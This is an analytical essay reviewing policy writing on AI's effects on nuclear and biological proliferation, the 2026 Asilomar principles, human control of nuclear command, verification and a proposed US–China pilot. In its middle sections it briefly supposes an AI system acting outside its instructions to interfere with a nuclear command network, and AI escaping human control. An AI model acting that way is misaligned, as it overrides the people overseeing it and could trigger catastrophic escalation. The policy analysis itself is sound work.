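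Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, which should have been an ideal case of technology spreading. Khan's stolen enrichment designs were incomplete and came without the experience of the people who made them. Pakistan took about six years to get a working machine, whereas countries that developed simpler designs themselves took two on average. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties. Because the customers all ordered similar parts, intelligence agencies also learned what to look for. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall and expects AI to have a small net effect as well.

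Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the hardware in such cases. It is commercial and general-purpose, so most states will already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. AI may also pass on the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

The reply is good on tacit knowledge but is less informative about the later stages. A hobbyist can master a small drone alone, whereas an enrichment programme needs materials, large plants and many people who work well together for years. The model also leaves out the reactions that Montgomery stresses. Its detector upgrades arrive on fixed dates, even though in Allison and Herzog's own history they came in response to alarming discoveries. If monitors caught a programme that had used AI, governments would probably bring the next upgrade forward.

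The experts consulted for *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) lean towards Montgomery's view. Bajema, who works at the same centre as Herzog, and Zarka spent a year gathering expert opinion through interviews, a survey and a workshop. For nuclear weapons, they expect AI to improve efficiency more than it widens access over the next five to ten years, with intent and physical barriers still decisive. They set speculative scenarios aside, so their findings are better evidence about the Limited and Disruptive paths than about the Transformative one.

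### How fast AI has improved since

The seven-month doubling on the Transformative path comes from "Ray's Law", a label that goes back to an industry analyst's blog post, Constellation Research's *Monday's Musings* (2025), which gives no data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had better evidence for the same figure. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

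The pace has since picked up. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which changed the doubling times by less than 10% but made the horizons themselves less certain. Allison and Herzog had treated seven months as the upper bound of current uncertainty. Using 89 days instead would raise R(10) only from 0.40 to about 0.43, because the result is already near its maximum of 0.45. The faster pace matters more for the choice between paths, because a plateau at graduate-student level, the premise of Limited AI, now looks unlikely.

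General capability is not a PET score, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can check, and that agents do worse on messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, add that progress is becoming harder to measure. Their tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running a secret weapons programme takes a great deal of judgement, as well as physical work that time horizons do not measure.

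Even within software, a doubling does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has 228 tasks to check its scale against, whereas the PET score has none. Faster progress in AI therefore makes the Transformative path more plausible but does not show that the world is on it.

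### Policy proposals

Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative to bring new detection tools into use before a crisis forces their adoption. It would include governments, the IAEA, the test-ban organisation and technology companies. Allison and Herzog want companies to be partners as well as regulated firms, a view that draws on Herzog's earlier work on NATO. The initiative could offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototype sensors and deploy promising ones quickly. Teams would also look for new ways to hide a programme, and their findings would guide the next upgrade.

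Verification rules would also have to change, because a treaty can lock in methods that later become obsolete. Allison and Herzog suggest clauses that allow revision, or standing technical bodies with the power to update the methods. The IAEA could regularly review whether to adopt techniques such as AI that flags anomalies, and groups of volunteer states could try them first. But a state that already refuses the Additional Protocol has little reason to let a technical committee add new methods later.

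On the PET side, Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. Developers publish the weights of such models, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so anyone can download and modify them. Controls could work only before publication, since no government can recall a file that people have already copied. They would also restrict many legitimate users, because the general scientific ability that worries Allison and Herzog also makes the models useful. Allison and Herzog do not say how capable a model would have to be before the controls applied.

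## Proposals for restraint before AI capabilities spread

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) extend the case for early restraint beyond export controls to AI's wider effects on nuclear and biological weapons. They use "anticipatory arms control" to mean seeking restraint before armed forces militarise a technology or it becomes hard to restrict. Shaw and Potter work with Herzog at the Middlebury centre, which Potter directs.

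### Why treaties fit AI poorly

Traditional arms control treaties limit things that states can define, count and monitor, such as missiles in silos. Shaw and colleagues argue that AI's main effects may come through the systems it changes. Better software for reading radar data, for instance, could alter how a government responds to a warning without adding any weapons for inspectors to count.

AI also has many civilian uses. Shaw and colleagues draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work suggests that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors would need close access to tell the uses apart, and closer access would expose more military and commercial secrets, so a government might refuse inspections even if it meant to comply.

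The pacing problem is another reason to act early, since markets and military rivalry both reward fast AI development. Restraint is much harder once a company has released a capability and nuclear planners or biology laboratories depend on it, so companies have to take part from the start.

Acting early has a drawback that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when people know least about what needs controlling. Shaw and colleagues face a version of this problem. They write that AI's threats depend far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions it may shape. Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives useful advice on enriching uranium, but not how a country's general staff will use the model three years later. Restraint at release therefore works better for limiting the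 spread of weapons knowledge than for reducing risks in nuclear command and control, where governments make the important choices.

### Between extinction and the "bomb in a cave"

Shaw and colleagues think that two ideas dominate discussion of AI risk and that both leave out too much. The first is that AI itself might cause human extinction or escape human control. The second, the "bomb in a cave", is that AI could let a terrorist group or a technically weak state bypass the material and organisational barriers to getting a weapon. They consider the second fear legitimate, especially in biology, but expect most nuclear and biological risks from AI to fall between the two.

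Their nuclear examples mostly involve capable states. A technically advanced country might use AI to get past the bottlenecks in making a weapon, which is the possibility Allison and Herzog model. An existing nuclear power might use purpose-built AI to design more sophisticated warheads. AI that helps leaders interpret warnings might lead them to believe that they have a brief advantage and should use it. Terrorists also appear, but they use AI to find weak points in a civilian nuclear plant, which doesn't require building a bomb.

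The concern in biology is that AI could make design work feel like following an assisted procedure, particularly when a user can pair it with a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers. Shaw and colleagues say that engineering a pandemic would still not be easy, but they worry that monitors might not know where to look until dangerous work was well under way.

American and Chinese security experts have described another case in this middle ground. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Such a crisis could happen without a superintelligent machine or a terrorist. The categories also overlap, because an AI system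 acting outside its instructions could start a crisis between two governments that both want to avoid one.

### The Asilomar conference

On 8 and 9 April 2026, Herzog's centre brought more than 100 people to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological domains. They came from AI companies, US national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and research institutes, according to the centre's report, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gave the keynote. George C. Lee II, a Middlebury alumnus, provided financial support. Herzog spoke on AI and escalation, and later presented proposals for governing AI in the nuclear domain.

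The organisers chose Asilomar for its history. In 1975, biologists met there to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so no research funder can impose rules on them in the same way.

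After the 2026 meeting, the conference secretariat, made up of Herzog and four colleagues, adopted seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, say that the secretariat based them on the experts' deliberations. The participants did not adopt the text themselves, and it binds no government or company. In brief, it calls for:

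- AI that strengthens the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons
- meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons
- governance that supports nonproliferation and strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or race for more weapons
- AI developers that help to anticipate and govern risks
- responsible and ethical use of AI in monitoring and verification
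- worldwide participation, with efforts to reduce the motives for seeking weapons alongside limits on access to dangerous capabilities
- safeguards against AI-made disinformation and against attacks on nuclear and biological facilities

Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they do not name, have endorsed the need for a continuing "Asilomar process". Supporting further meetings is a smaller commitment than accepting the principles. The centre plans a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

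Shaw and colleagues also warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. The first meeting did not fully address this concern. The *CNS Conference Agenda* (2026) lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from a Chinese or Russian institution. Two Stanford experts covered China, Europe and Russia in the session on international perspectives.

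### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Under the Asilomar principles, AI must not start, authorise "or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. The last phrase extends the rule to machines that have no access to the launch system but could still cause a launch by giving a president a false picture of events.

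People must also be able to review and override an AI system's output, even when time is short. Berke and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. This tendency is risky in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 events a year and wrongly reports one of them as an attack, while the true chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year. The system is right 99.99% of the time, yet it will produce about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. An officer who trusts its alarms because of its overall accuracy will almost always be wrong.

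In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Petrov could reason this way because the warning was simple. A single assessment that an AI system has produced from thousands of pieces of intelligence is much harder to question.

The principles therefore require any AI that supports nuclear decisions to be auditable in both its data and its logic. Civilian and military authorities should be able to check, in peacetime and during a crisis, what information went into the system, where it came from, and how the system used it to reach a conclusion. Tracing the logic is difficult with machine learning because the reasoning is spread across vast numbers of learned values. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, though, so officials would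 have to do nearly all of this work in advance.

Even a person with full authority to say no may decide badly, and keeping a human in charge does little good if that person has no time to think. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information.

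Under the strictest part of this principle, states should deploy new intelligence and surveillance systems, and new command and control architectures, only when someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. This applies whether or not the systems use AI. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the new system, whereas armed forces normally ask whether a system works better than the old one.

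It is hard to see how anyone could meet this standard with much confidence. There is no record of nuclear wars to calculate the risk from, so the evidence would have to come from exercises, simulations and studies of past false alarms. A system can also lower one risk while raising another. Sensors that track an enemy's mobile missiles might reduce false alarms at home but make the enemy fear losing those missiles in a first strike, giving it a reason to fire early. Ageing systems have their own dangers, so refusing to replace them may not be safer. The standard would still be useful as a question that governments had to answer in writing before buying any system.

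### Whether limits on nuclear AI could be verified

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who spoke at the Asilomar conference, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that states are unlikely to agree on international limits in this area because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and engineers could change the software after they left. Inspectors would also need to know how officers used the software in practice, since officers in one headquarters might treat its output as advice while those in another effectively let it make the decision.

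Shaw and colleagues cite Lin's article on how AI may affect the interpretation of warnings, but they do not answer this objection. The audits in the Asilomar principles do not resolve it either, at least as written, because a state's own authorities could conduct them without showing a rival anything.

Lin and the Asilomar secretariat both want meaningful human control. Lin also argues that each state can reduce the risks from its own use of AI by favouring applications where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the results, clear criteria exist for judging performance, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Lin adds that AI could sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

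Restraint can last without verification when it serves the state practising it. No government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so most have a selfish reason to keep a person in the chain of command. That reason is weaker for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders, because automatic retaliation might look like the only way to deter an attack. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose.

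Governments have made some political commitments without solving the verification problem. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which an interview in War on the Rocks describes as part of "modest progress". The same interview reports that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations involving Iran. A commitment about the launch decision does not cover this earlier work, even though it shapes what leaders believe when they decide.

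### What AI developers would have to do

Under the Asilomar principles, developers should assess new capabilities before releasing them, including whether a model lowers the practical barriers to a weapon and whether it changes anyone's incentives to acquire or use one. Developers should then support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Berke and colleagues call AI companies "geopolitical actors" and say the companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations should put preventing extinction risks first. Much of this would require new laws, but the principles do not specify what the laws should contain or how dangerous a model must be before the laws apply.

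In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain why neither companies nor governments can decide alone which AI capabilities to restrain. A company is usually the first to see that its model has a new ability, but it may not know whether that ability would help someone build a weapon. Weapons experts can judge that, but they often learn of the ability too late. Herzog and colleagues therefore propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

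As an example of current practice, Herzog and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision on 7 April 2026, the day before the conference, to restrict public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. This shows that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and Herzog and colleagues complain that the industry has often failed to restrict models that make money.

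A forum would do more to improve such decisions than to change the incentives behind them. If its members withheld a model and a competitor outside the forum released a similar one, the members would lose customers and the capability would spread anyway. Secrecy is another obstacle, since government experts cannot freely tell a company's engineers which details of weapon design matter most. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many firms and investors do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. The next phase of the process, they argue, should reach these firms and investors.

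### AI as an aid to verification

AI could also help inspectors. Shaw and colleagues suggest using it to improve analysis of satellite images and to combine purchasing records, orders for biological materials and other signals that mean little on their own. Digital twins, which are computer models of real facilities, could help inspectors prepare better questions before a visit.

Under the Asilomar principles, these tools would have to meet existing standards of explainability, objectivity, validity and data provenance, and people would be accountable for the final judgement. These standards matter because verification has to persuade governments. If an agency told its member states that an algorithm had given a site a 93% chance of being an enrichment plant, the accused state would ask what the estimate was based on, and its allies would reject the finding if nobody could explain it. Validity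 will be particularly hard to establish for secret nuclear programmes, because so few have been discovered that there are hardly any real examples to train or test a detector on.

Berke and colleagues also want the detection models kept secure. A government that obtained a copy could run images of its own secret site through the model, then alter buildings, traffic or purchases until the model no longer flagged the site. This security conflicts with explainability, because an agency that explains exactly why it suspects a site also tells other states what to hide. Agencies could give a full explanation to a few trusted technical experts and a shorter one to everyone else, but suspicious governments might not accept this.

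### Nuclear analogies and their critics

In this work, Herzog mostly draws historical comparisons with forums of scientists. Shaw and colleagues take inspiration from the 1975 Asilomar meeting and the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for their work against nuclear weapons. At Pugwash, scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss subjects their governments would not. Shaw and colleagues think AI fits poorly into the tradition of nuclear treaties, so they do not offer those treaties as a template.

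Some people, including OpenAI's leaders in 2023, have suggested an "IAEA for AI", an international agency that would inspect advanced AI development as the IAEA inspects nuclear programmes. Neither *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* nor the Asilomar principles mentions the idea, so neither shows whether Herzog supports or opposes it.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison more broadly. It argues that AI is not itself a weapon and that most of its uses will be commercial or in military areas such as decision support. AI is also harder to keep from others than nuclear technology because it has no controllable ingredient like enriched uranium. The essay accepts that AI might help a country build weapons, but notes that more physics PhDs would help too, and governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons.

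Shaw and colleagues already accept much of this. They want to protect the aims of nonproliferation without copying its system of counting and inspecting materials, so the criticism applies better to an "IAEA for AI" than to their proposal. The comparison with physicists is also imperfect, because a country needs years to train a physicist, who may refuse to work on a bomb or tell someone about it, whereas anyone with the weights of a capable model can copy it in minutes. The point about keeping AI from others is harder to answer, because if competitors can soon match whatever a careful company withholds, early restraint achieves little beyond delay.

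In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The existing ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, partly supports that view because it still has no effective means of verification. The Asilomar process avoids part of the objection by starting with companies and experts, who can act without a treaty. But if it never leads to binding rules, it will depend on the companies' continued goodwill.

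### Diplomacy in 2026 and the proposed US–China pilot

Formal diplomacy offers few openings for restraint. The 2026 review conference of the NPT ended without a consensus document, and Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had removed all language on AI from the draft. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025), Alvira described earlier discussions of AI at NPT meetings as vague, expected resistance to sensitive subjects such as command and control, and recommended starting with technical uses, particularly AI that supports IAEA safeguards. Other international meetings have made more progress, including the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the separate summits on responsible military AI. But Shaw and colleagues think these are so broad that nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked.

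Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. It doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach with three major nuclear powers, but suggests that agreements on nuclear AI might be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear or AI questions. China and the United States have at least kept talking. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

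In *How Nuclear Security Can Help Bring the US and China Together on AI*, Herzog proposes a six-month US–China pilot to test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities against theft, sabotage and terrorism, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The centre also lists his 2026 essay *From Proliferation to Restraint*, which it describes as an account of how AI is reshaping the politics of weapons of mass destruction.

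The pilot's subject is well chosen. At a meeting of American and Chinese experts, participants judged cooperation most likely on technical matters and incident prevention, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). They also saw room to discuss how to stop non-state groups from using AI to obtain sensitive nuclear technology and materials. Neither government wants terrorists to steal nuclear material, and either can guard a civilian plant without revealing anything about its arsenal.

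Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a precedent: a training centre near Beijing that the two countries built together under a 2011 agreement. It opened in 2016 and teaches staff how to protect nuclear material.

Six months would probably be too short to measure a reduction in theft or sabotage, because both are rare. The two sides would have to use staged intrusions or old security records instead, and even those could expose weaknesses at real plants. Success would be useful evidence that American and Chinese specialists can evaluate an AI system together. It would be much weaker evidence that their governments could accept limits on AI in nuclear command and control, where each would have to trust the other about systems it could not inspect.
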